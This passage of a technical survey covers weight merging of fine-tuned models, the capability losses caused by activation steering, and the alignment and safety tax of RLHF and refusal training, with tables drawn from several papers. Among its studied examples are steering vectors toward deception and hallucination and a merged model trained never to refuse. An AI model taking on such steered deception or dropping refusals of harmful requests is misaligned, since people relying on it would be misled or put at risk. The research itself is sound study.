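| Models merged | Adding task vectors | TIES | TSV-Merge | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −1.41 | −0.47 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +0.14 | −1.75 | −1.23 |
| 8 | +0.87 | +0.17 | −2.00 | −2.70 |
| 12 | +1.02 | +0.13 | −2.36 | −5.36 |

Single fine-tuned versions scored on average 1.11 points lower than the unedited model, but merging them by addition produced a small gain. With six or more models, every merge by addition beat the unedited model. TIES merges scored close to the unedited model throughout, and the TIES merge of all 12 versions of Qwen3-8B scored slightly below it.

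The ranking was very different on image classifiers. In the eight-task CLIP experiment by Li and colleagues, TSV-Merge reached 84.0% and Iso-C 83.1%, far above the 69.1% for addition. Hitit and colleagues suggest that these two methods need models fine-tuned on distinct, well-defined tasks. The length of the edit is another likely cause of the difference. In Hitit and colleagues' experiments, TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the original model than addition or TIES did, and the larger distances coincided with larger losses.

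Hitit and colleagues also tested how λ affected merges of all 12 models. Their software normalizes the merge by default, so with equal weights it divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of models. With normalization, accuracy stayed flat from λ = 0.1 to 1.9 and dropped clearly only when they extended the sweep to 10. Without it, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9.

These two results describe different parts of the same curve. With 12 models, a normalized λ of 1.2 gives exactly the same weights as an unnormalized λ of 0.1. Hitit and colleagues found that the task vectors were nearly orthogonal. If they also had equal length r, the edits would have these sizes:

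| Setting | Share of each update applied | Length of the merged edit |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized, λ = 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.03r |
| Normalized, λ = 1 | 8.3% | 0.29r |
| Normalized, λ = 1.9 | 16% | 0.55r |
| Normalized, λ = 10 | 83% | 2.9r |
| Unnormalized, λ = 0.1 | 10% | 0.35r |
| Unnormalized, λ = 1 | 100% | 3.5r |
| Unnormalized, λ = 1.9 | 190% | 6.6r |

If changing λ hardly affects a merged model, the merged update may therefore just be very small. Hitit and colleagues likewise explain that averaging makes the update so small that even λ = 1.9 leaves the model close to where it started.

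At a normalized λ of 1, each of the 12 models contributes a twelfth of its update. If behavioral change is proportional to λ, merging in a version trained never to refuse would give the merged model only about a twelfth of that change. Hitit and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy, not behavior, so a flat accuracy curve in their experiments doesn't show that the merged model kept any of the 12 behaviors.

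The same problem affects their evidence that well-separated skills don't interfere. They merged three mathematics models and three medical models based on Qwen3, and the merge of all six scored almost the same in each subject as a merge of only that subject's three models. The two skills may coexist, but the similar scores could equally mean that neither merge changed the model much, since going from three models to six halves each one's share of a normalized merge.

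TIES was much more sensitive to λ. As λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9, its accuracy fell steadily regardless of the share of changes kept, and the merged update quickly grew longer. Hitit and colleagues therefore used λ = 0.1 in the main comparison, which helps explain why TIES stayed so close to the unedited model. They suspect that TIES removes the changes that keep a plain average short. Trimming discards small changes that would pull the average toward zero, and the sign rule discards changes that would cancel others. In the example with +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, TIES doubles the change from 0.2 to 0.4.

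### Task vectors of different lengths

All this arithmetic assumes that the task vectors are about equally long, but ordinary training choices can make them very unequal. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate gave task vectors five to seven times as long.

For two orthogonal vectors, let δ be the shorter vector's length divided by the longer one's. Yoshida and colleagues show that the sum of the vectors has a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + δ²) with the longer vector and δ/√(1 + δ²) with the shorter one. If one vector is six times as long as the other, these values are 0.99 and 0.16, so the sum points almost entirely along the longer vector.

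The sum still contains all of the short vector, but that vector shrinks with the rest when the researcher lowers λ to keep the merged edit to a reasonable size. Suppose one of eight orthogonal vectors has length 6r and the other seven have length r. Their sum has length √43 × r ≈ 6.6r, and reducing it to r takes a λ of about 0.15. Each of the seven ordinary tasks then gets 15% of its update, compared with 35% if all eight vectors had length r.

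Yoshida and colleagues tested this mismatch on image classifiers and on language models. They fine-tuned the language models (two versions of RoBERTa, an older model, and Llama-2-7B) on four text classification tasks. Normalized accuracy fell in every case:

| Model | Merging method | Similar lengths | Mismatched lengths | Mismatched, corrected with DisTaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (images) | Addition | 78.0% | 71.8% | 78.2% |
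| CLIP ViT-B/32 (images) | TIES | 82.0% | 66.4% | 81.0% |
| RoBERTa-large (text) | Addition | 82.4% | 58.1% | 80.5% |
| RoBERTa-large (text) | TIES | 80.7% | 51.3% | 75.9% |
| Llama-2-7B (text) | Addition | 91.7% | 64.7% | 91.1% |
| Llama-2-7B (text) | TIES | 80.7% | 47.7% | 51.6% |

Mismatched lengths hurt TIES more than addition in all three models. This is plausible because TIES's trimming and sign rules both depend on the size of the changes. If one vector's changes are six times larger than the others', it will determine the sign of most of the weights it changes.

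The obvious remedy is to rescale the vectors to similar lengths, by shrinking the long ones or stretching the short ones. To compare these options, Yoshida and colleagues took single task vectors for the eight image tasks and varied λ from 0 to 3. Accuracy on the vector's own task stayed close to the fine-tuned model's over a broad range of λ below 1, and was sometimes higher. It fell as λ rose above 1, and at λ = 3 it was below the unedited model's accuracy on every task. A larger CLIP model showed the same pattern.

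This is what we would expect if the task's loss were a parabola with its minimum where fine-tuning ends, at λ = 1. The loss above that minimum would be proportional to (λ − 1)². At λ = 2 the model would then be no better at the task than it was before the edit, and at λ = 3 the excess loss would be four times what it was before the edit. Language models don't always follow this curve. The personality edits, for example, kept getting stronger up to λ = 2.

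Yoshida and colleagues therefore advise matching lengths by shrinking the long vectors. Stretching the short ones instead would mean multiplying them by five to seven, far beyond the point where the image classifiers failed. But shrinking alone recovered only a little of the accuracy lost in the image merges. Shrinking a vector to a sixth of its length leaves only a sixth of its update, so the model does worse on that vector's task.

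DisTaC scales the long vector down to the average length of the others. To restore performance on that task, it then trains the weakened model for 500 steps to reproduce the outputs of the full-strength one, with a penalty for moving far from the new starting point. This training needs examples of the task but no correct answers. In the image experiments, the vector ended up only about 10% longer than its target length. The method evidently finds a shorter update that works nearly as well. Adjusting λ could not do this, because λ only moves the model along a fixed direction. For Llama-2-7B, DisTaC worked well with addition but barely helped TIES.

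The source models' confidence can also affect the merged model. When Yoshida and colleagues trained the image classifiers with label smoothing, which makes a model less confident in its answers, normalized accuracy after addition fell from 78.0% to 58.3%, a bigger drop than mismatched lengths caused. If a classifier scores the right answer only slightly above the others, a smaller disturbance is probably enough to switch it to a wrong one. The effect did not carry over to every language model. Label smoothing slightly raised Llama-2-7B's result after addition, from 91.7% to 95.1%.

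### Layers that are sensitive to magnitude

A merge can also be too strong in some layers and too weak in others. Li and colleagues tested this in image classifiers by scaling one layer's part of a task vector at a time. In some layers, lengthening that part even slightly lowered accuracy substantially. They argue that the loss has the sharpest curvature in these layers. The layers were largely the same across tasks, so researchers can identify them with a general set of images unrelated to the tasks being merged.

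Their method, MAGIC, corrects the length of a merged update layer by layer. One version needs no task examples and calculates each layer's scaling factor from the lengths and directions of the task vectors. For orthogonal vectors, its formula reduces to λ = 1/√n, the same value as the heuristic above. Li and colleagues apply the factor in the ten most sensitive layers only if it shortens the update, and in all other layers only if it lengthens the update.

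On the eight image tasks, this version raised average accuracy after the updates were added together from 69.1% to 76.6%. Adding a second correction, based on one unlabeled image per task, raised it to 78.9%, and scene recognition recovered from 55.2% to 66.8%. Moving λ from 0.30 to 0.35 in every layer would probably not improve accuracy this much, so treating layers separately seems to help. But protecting the sensitive layers explains only part of the benefit, because the method still performed well when the researchers gave no layers special treatment.

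There is less evidence from language models, and it covers only the results of the correction, not the sensitivity of individual layers. For the merge of the two Llama-2-7B models, MAGIC raised the AlpacaEval score from 42.6 to 51.2 and the GSM8K score from 43.8 to 51.1. Chat and mathematics both improved, so the uncorrected merge probably applied too little of each update. On 11 language tasks with T0, an older instruction-following model, the average gain was only 0.7 points.

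Li and colleagues gained accuracy by restoring length that merging had removed, whereas Hitit and colleagues found that longer merged updates were associated with larger performance losses. These findings are compatible because Li and colleagues tested the skills that the source models were trained for, while Hitit and colleagues used general benchmarks. A longer update can restore more of a trained skill and still damage unrelated knowledge. Li and colleagues did not run a general knowledge test such as MMLU on the corrected Llama-2-7B merge, so they would not have detected such damage.

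## Measured losses under steering vectors

Mild steering usually lowers scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests by a few percentage points at most. The model's generated text can deteriorate much further, and the steering strength at which this happens depends on the behavior, the model and how the researcher builds and applies the vector.

The 2024 paper that introduced contrastive activation addition steered two Llama 2 chat models toward seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that the models' MMLU scores fell by only a couple of points at strengths of 1 and −1, but that GPT-4 and human readers found that large strengths made open-ended answers worse.

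### Knowledge and moral judgment

The most detailed recent measurements of knowledge come from an experiment on moral dilemmas. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) paired each dilemma with a version that adds a reason to break a moral rule, such as good consequences, vivid suffering or a family tie. For each kind of reason, they averaged the differences in activations between the two versions to get a steering vector. They added each vector to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with α from −5 to 5, then restored the activation's original length so that α changed only its direction.

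On 32 held-out dilemmas, each unit of α raised the probability of choosing to break the rule by 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the vector. MMLU accuracy changed as follows:

| α | Consequences | Suffering | Family ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 67.7% | 65.8% | 65.7% |
| −3 | 68.2% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| −1 | 68.6% | 68.3% | 68.2% |
| 0 | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 1 | 68.7% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
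| 3 | 68.5% | 68.3% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 67.8% | 66.9% | 67.0% |

The approximation for small edits fits the losses well, even though it describes a quantity other than accuracy. For the suffering vector, fitting the slope and curvature to the scores at α = −5 and 5 gives a loss of 0.098α² − 0.11α points. This formula predicts losses of 1.2 points at α = −3 and 0.6 at α = 3, and the measured losses are 1.3 and 0.5. The slope term also explains why accuracy falls by half a point at α = −1 but doesn't fall at α = 1.

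With the suffering vector at α = 5, MMLU accuracy fell by 3.5 points in the humanities but only 0.3 in science and mathematics. Some of the humanities questions are about moral disputes, so part of that loss may be the intended change in moral judgment rather than a loss of knowledge.

Sauter and Schirmer also ran ETHICS, a five-part benchmark of moral judgment, and some scores improved. Accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 70.8% to 72.2% with the suffering vector at α = 4, but fell to 58.6% at α = −5. At α = 5, the same vector lowered accuracy on virtue from 86.8% to 78.3% and on utilitarianism from 70.1% to 61.2%.

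The other two parts, deontology and justice, stayed at 49.7% and 50.1% at every strength. This isn't evidence of robustness, because the questions have two possible answers and the model was already scoring at chance, with little accuracy to lose. Averaging over all five parts therefore understates the damage to the other three. With the consequences vector at α = −5, the average fell by 4.0 points over all five parts and by 6.6 over the three whose scores changed. Sauter and Schirmer summarize the loss as 1 to 3 points across benchmarks, which is about right for MMLU but too low for ETHICS.

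### Much larger losses from feature steering

*Mind the Performance Gap* reports much larger accuracy losses from Auto Steer, a method that changes a model's behavior through features of its internal representations. Accuracy dropped from 66% to 46% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a relative loss of 30%, and from 87% to 73% in a 70-billion-parameter one, a relative loss of 16%. Judged coherence fell from 4.62 to 2.24 in the smaller model and from 4.94 to 3.89 in the larger one. A simple prompt changed behavior only modestly but left performance at the level of the unsteered models.

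A 20-point drop is about six times the largest MMLU loss in the moral-judgment experiment, which used a model of the same size. The two edits may have had very different relative strengths. The test format probably matters too, since Raj's steered models lost more on GSM8K than on multiple-choice tests. *Mind the Performance Gap* covers one steering method, one benchmark and one model family, so it doesn't establish that feature steering always causes losses this large.

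### Fluency and faithfulness in summaries

Summarization can show whether a steered model still reports what its source text says. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models (0.6 to 70 billion parameters) while the models summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The vectors targeted topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability.

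For one sweep, GPT-5 mini graded the summaries from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the source, fluency and simplicity. Positive α made the text simpler and negative α made it more complex:

| α | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
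| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Simplicity peaks at α = 0.5, with almost no loss. Stronger steering toward simplicity only makes the summaries worse. Complexity keeps increasing up to α = −5, but most of the gain comes by −1, and fluency falls from 0.94 to 0.38 between −1 and −2.

These scores don't follow the quadratic rule. Fluency falls by 0.05 at α = 1, so under the rule it should fall by 0.20 at α = 2, but it falls by 0.53. By α = 5 the curve has flattened because the score is already near its minimum.

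Braun and colleagues read the summaries and saw two stages of decline. The model first invented details that suited the steering, such as good news that wasn't in the article when they steered toward positive sentiment. At higher strengths, it repeated words associated with the target. Invented facts were more common under sentiment steering than under readability steering, which may be why fluency falls before faithfulness in the table.

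Toxicity had no useful range in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, because toxic language appeared only at strengths of about 2 and above, while quality declined sharply beyond 1. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which taught the model to avoid the text that the vector promotes. At strengths high enough to overcome that training, the output is mostly repeated toxic words. For sentiment, by contrast, similarity to human-written reference summaries was stable at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5.

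Combining steering with a prompt that asks for the same behavior reduced the steering strength (α) needed. In Gemma 3 12B, steering alone took an α of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point on a scale from −1 to 1. With the prompt, 0.5 was enough. If the loss from steering is quadratic, a third of the strength should cause about a ninth of the loss. The actual reduction was probably smaller, because adding the prompt also increased the loss at a given strength. Even so, the combination gave the best overall trade-off at moderate strengths.

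Braun and colleagues also tried switching the steering off for any token whose activation was already further toward the target than the average positive training example. This reduced the damage in Gemma 3 4B but also weakened the steering's effect.

### Fifty behaviors in one model

A much broader survey found that the target behavior usually peaks at a moderate steering strength, while coherence falls steadily as strength increases. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviors, including double spacing, deception and imitating Marie Curie. Each vector came from 200 examples, half with prompts that encouraged the behavior and half with prompts for its opposite or a neutral answer. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance to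 the question.

For most behaviors, trait scores rose at low coefficients and then fell. A minority, mostly formatting behaviors, benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance declined from the start and approached zero at the highest coefficients. The theory described earlier predicts that the target concept keeps gaining probability as the coefficient increases, but a judge can't give incoherent text a high trait score.

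Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. They averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, so they may include many at coefficients nobody would choose in practice. They show that careless steering is very damaging, but they are a poor estimate of the loss at a well-chosen setting.

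The average trait scores varied widely between types of behavior:

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. This reasonably explains the result on public figures, where quality also fell earliest in the sweep. The evidence on the other types is less consistent. Stock characters reached some of the highest peaks in the sweep and personality traits peaked lower, but the table ranks them in the opposite order.

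Some steered behaviors are themselves losses of capability. Steering toward hallucination, for example, raised the judged rate of made-up content by more than 60 points compared with prompting. Lower factual accuracy is the intended effect of such a vector, so it shouldn't count as a side effect. This may be why hallucination was the only persona for which Izawa and colleagues saw MMLU change by more than half a percent.

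### Why some behaviors need a stronger push

A behavior is harder to steer when the examples used to build the vector point in different directions. Braun tested this on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the personality and attitudes of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each set, Braun measured the cosine similarity between the vector and the activation difference from each pair of answers. In sets with higher average similarity, steering had a stronger effect and shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on fewer questions.

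The distance between the positive and negative examples mattered too, once Braun divided it by their spread:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the steering direction, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 4 units apart, raising both standard deviations from 1 to 4 lowers d′ from 4 to 1. Sets with a higher d′ were easier to steer.

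Bas and Novak found no such relation. Across their 50 behaviors, the separation between positive and negative examples correlated at −0.045 with the average trait score. They measured separation without dividing by the spread, which could explain the disagreement with Braun. They also scored free text, whereas Braun looked at the choice between two answers.

Braun did not measure capability loss, so the connection to it is indirect. A behavior whose vector has a weak effect needs a larger α to produce the same change, and a larger α normally causes more capability loss. Changing the wording of the examples is unlikely to help much, because vectors that Braun built from seven prompt formats, with and without instructions and worked examples, performed about equally well even though they pointed in different directions.

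### The number of contrast examples

Adding more examples makes the vector less noisy. Suppose every activation difference has length 1 and any two of them have a cosine similarity of c. The average of n differences then has a squared length of

c + (1 − c)/n

The first term is the part that all the examples share, and the second is noise that happens not to cancel. Sauter and Schirmer measured c at about 0.20 for two of their moral vectors and 0.13 for the third, using the prompt format they chose for steering. With c = 0.20:

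| Examples | Shared part (squared) | Noise (squared) | Cosine with the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.98 |
| 150 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

At a given α, the 10-example and 100-example vectors push equally far in the shared direction, but the noise in the 10-example vector is about 3.2 times as long. If capability loss depended only on the vector's squared length, the 10-example vector would cause 35% more loss for the same useful push.

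Braun found similar results. For most of the 36 question sets, a steering vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one computed from 500 pairs, and with 150 pairs the similarity was above 0.95. Sets that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs to reach a stable direction.

Bas and Novak tested how the number of examples used to build a vector affects steering. With more examples, trait scores peaked at a higher coefficient, and the text also broke down at a higher coefficient. The plotted results cover only one persona, a vegan, so the size of the benefit for others is uncertain. Some of the benefit may also be an artifact of scale, because the 100-example vector in the calculation above is 14% shorter than the 10-example one, and the same coefficient therefore makes a smaller edit. Bas and Novak did see the differences shrink as they added examples. Comparing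 the vectors at equal relative strength would separate the benefit of more examples from the effect of vector length.

### Layers, token positions and model size

The best layer for detecting a behavior isn't always a good layer for steering it. Sauter and Schirmer chose layers by training a simple classifier to tell the two versions of a dilemma apart. For the consequences vector, the classifier was most accurate at a deep layer, but steering there had little effect, so they used a middle layer. They found that adding the vector at every token worked much better than adding it only at the last token of the prompt.

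Larger models usually lose less. Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed more coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, and the two Llama models in *Mind the Performance Gap* follow the same pattern. Braun and colleagues suggest that additional layers help absorb the disturbance. That is a guess, and it's hard to test because published models differ in much more than their number of layers.

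The starting prompt matters as well. Izawa and colleagues give sample answers from Qwen2.5-7B Instruct after a prompt that already asked for the persona. Both the humorous persona and the "loser" persona, a defeatist one, have scores from 0 to 100:

| α | Humor | Coherence (humorous) | Defeatism | Coherence (defeatist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
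| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

The prompt had already made the model humorous, so steering at α = 1 added only 3 points of humor while lowering coherence by 33. The defeatist answer had more room to change, and its trait score rose 35 points while coherence fell 19. Each row shows one answer per persona, so the exact figures mean little, but the full experiment also found that coherence collapsed fastest when steering pushed a trait to extremes. Removing a trait did less damage until steering went well past neutral.

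### Steering only selected attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspect that much of the incoherence comes from information in the steering vector that is unrelated to the persona, because the residual stream mixes the output of many layers. They therefore looked for where the persona enters the residual stream.

Each attention layer consists of many heads, which work in parallel and add their results:

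attention(h) = o₁W₁ + o₂W₂ + …

where oᵢ is the output of head i and Wᵢ is the matrix that carries it into the residual stream. Comparing persona vectors from layer to layer, Izawa and colleagues found that their direction changed abruptly at one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. They then ranked the heads in that layer by how much each contributed to the layer's overall persona vector. The same three heads came out on top for nearly every persona.

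Switching off these heads and the top-ranked heads in a few other layers greatly weakened personas set by the prompt, but coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Evidently the persona depends on heads that matter little for factual knowledge.

To steer, they add α times each selected head's own average difference, dᵢ, to its output. Since the heads' results simply add up, this is the same as adding

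α(d₁W₁ + d₂W₂ + d₃W₃)

to the residual stream just after attention. Steering three heads is therefore ordinary steering with a different vector. Any advantage over steering the residual stream at that point must come from the vector's direction, once the lengths are matched.

Izawa and colleagues swept α at each location and plotted trait scores against coherence. To compare the resulting frontiers, they found the highest trait score available at each level of coherence from 80 upward and averaged these scores. The results for amplifying three personas were:

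| Where they steered | Qwen, humorous | Llama, defeatist | Llama, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |

Steering the three heads doubled the highest humor score Qwen could reach while its text stayed coherent. The gain for the defeatist persona in Llama was small, and for hallucination, steering the residual stream after attention worked better. Across amplification and suppression of six personas, steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. Llama's three exceptions all involved amplifying a harmful trait.

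The hallucination result needs some caution because the judge's instructions reserve a coherence score of 100 for answers without hallucinations. A model therefore loses coherence points for hallucinating.

The advantage of steering heads also shrinks on other tests. When Izawa and colleagues suppressed a trait, steering the heads preserved MMLU and IFEval scores best. When they amplified harmful traits, steering the residual stream sometimes preserved these scores better. They suggest that harmful answers use circuits that overlap with those for factual reasoning and instruction following. If so, no small set of heads could isolate the harmful answers.

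The method may be less suited to larger models. In Gemma 3 12B and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, several layers contained such heads, and the best layer in Qwen3 varied with the trait. The problem may also be milder in larger models, at least in Gemma, whose text stayed coherent even at its highest trait score.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

Another way to reduce the loss is to prepare the model in advance. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) describes KL-then-steer, which fine-tunes a model while steering it at random. Each batch of training text gets a randomly chosen steering vector, multiplied by a random strength between −c and c. The training then penalizes

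KL(p_v‖p)

where p_v is the steered model's probabilities and p is the original model's. The model learns to give its usual answers despite the vector, and later steering should then disturb it less.

Taken too far, this fine-tuning would also remove the intended effect of steering, since the penalty doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. *Steering Without Side Effects* acknowledges this problem in theory but reports a better result in practice. The fine-tuning can also harm the unsteered model. To limit this, the researchers left some batches unsteered and searched for training settings that preserved the original performance, though they found such settings hard to find.

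## The capability cost of alignment training

Training a model to be helpful or safe often weakens some of its other abilities, but the size of the loss varies widely. Safety training on 1,000 examples cut one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. Another method made a model of the same size much safer with a loss of less than a point. The difference seems to depend partly on how much training changes the model and partly on how closely the training text resembles what the model would have written itself.

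### Training length and reward as edit strength

Research on the alignment tax goes back to 2021, when Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found no significant tax from aligning a model through its prompt, without changing its weights. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported a significant tax from RLHF while developing OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) recounts both results and provides the most systematic early measurement.

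RLHF's nearest equivalents to a coefficient like λ or α are the settings that determine how far training moves the model, such as the number of steps, the learning rate and the penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. The reward measures behavioral change rather than the edit itself, but it usually rises as the model moves away from its starting point. If reward grows with the square root of KL divergence, as it did in the 2022 experiments on helpful and harmless assistants, doubling the gain in reward takes four times the divergence.

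Training can also be too strong. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Lin and colleagues got higher rewards as they lowered the KL penalty from 0.3 to 0.05. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward, typically with sudden refusals and unfinished sentences.

### Losses as reward rises

For their main experiment, Lin and colleagues used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. They fine-tuned it to follow instructions and then applied RLHF through rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the current model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. They measured the decline in capability relative to the instruction-tuned model, so their results exclude any decline caused by instruction tuning itself.

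The tests covered common sense (multiple-choice questions from ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French to English. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

The local approximation predicts an early rise like this when a model can still improve on the test. Someone who tested only common sense early in training would have concluded that RLHF had no alignment tax.

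### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

Lin and colleagues then compared ways to reduce the tax. They stopped training early, penalized changes to the weights or the outputs, and restricted training to LoRA, which learns small additions to the weight matrices. They also averaged the weights from before and after RLHF, which is equivalent to scaling the RLHF update by a coefficient λ between 0 and 1.

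Every method reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward somewhat. Averaging had a better trade-off frontier between the two than nearly all the other methods, and with PPO it also beat KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest mixture used only about 1.6 billion of the model's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens (about 0.13%), so it probably contained few examples of many abilities.

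The quadratic rule explains why applying part of an update can be a good tradeoff, but not why averaging should beat early stopping or a KL penalty, which also produce smaller edits. Lin and colleagues propose that the averaged model benefits from a wider range of features, the cues a model uses to solve a task.

Suppose two models each rely on n features, share n_o of them, and are trained for similar tasks. Each feature fails with probability p. In a simplified classifier, each model's accuracy is F((1 − p)√n), where F is an increasing function. The accuracy of their equal average is

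F((1 − p) × √2 n / √(n + n_o))

The average therefore performs like a single model with 2n²/(n + n_o) features. If n is 16, that is 32 features when the models share none, about 21 when they share half, and 16 when they share all. In this theory, averaging doesn't help for unrelated tasks. The theory covers only one layer and an equal average, so it can't be used to predict the best λ for a transformer.

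### Separate ratios for different layers

Early layers tend to represent simple properties of text that many tasks need, so the theory predicts that averaging will help most there. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only layers 1 to 8 improved both the reward and the capability scores, which suggests that the full-strength update to those layers was too strong even for raising reward. The same pattern appeared with PPO and with DPO, a method that trains directly on preferred and rejected answers.

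Their layer-wise method, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each block its own ratio:

1. Choose the average ratio for the whole model, which sets the overall strength.
2. Have the fully trained model answer the RLHF prompts, and sample about 2,000 of its highest-scoring answers.
3. Adjust the three ratios, keeping their average fixed, until the merged model gives those answers the highest probability.

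The method needs no data on the abilities it is meant to protect, and adjusting only three numbers limits overfitting. Using six or nine blocks raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension. The resulting frontier was slightly worse, though still better than with a single ratio.

On two versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO, the results were:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading (F1) | Common sense (accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) |
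|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34% | 36.55 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55% | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3% | 38.09 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4% | 38.71 |

Every score improved, but none by more than 1.5 points. Without scores from before DPO, it isn't clear how much of the lost capability the method recovered.

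Lin and colleagues recommend an average ratio of 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without lowering the reward. According to their formula, this applies only a fifth of the RLHF update. Keeping the whole gain in reward with so small a share would be surprising, since behavior usually changes roughly in proportion to λ. A formula in the appendix adds to the doubt, because its three ratios sum to the chosen value instead of averaging to it. Testing several values is therefore safer than copying 0.2.

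### The safety tax on reasoning models

Much larger losses appeared in 2025, when researchers applied safety training to reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three such models, each with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning written by a DeepSeek-R1 model.

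The table gives accuracy on GPQA's science questions and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer:

| Model | Safety training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1% |
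| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| LIMO-32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 34.9% | 1.2% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 15 to 23 points. On s1.1-32B, average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying Qwen model scored before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the same average to 56.3%.

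The LIMO result shows that a model can lose accuracy without becoming safer. Training on SafeChain lowered that model's accuracy by 8 points, and its harmful answers rose by one point. DeepSeek's model lost only one point of accuracy with the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that the data did less damage there because a related model had written it. But SafeChain also reduced the DeepSeek model's harmful answers by only 9 points, compared with 30 for s1.1-32B, so the edit may have been weaker.

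### Rewriting the safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether unfamiliar training text causes the safety tax. Before training s1.1-7B, they asked it to restate each safety example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite ran too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original text. They then trained the model separately on the original and rewritten sets, with the same settings.

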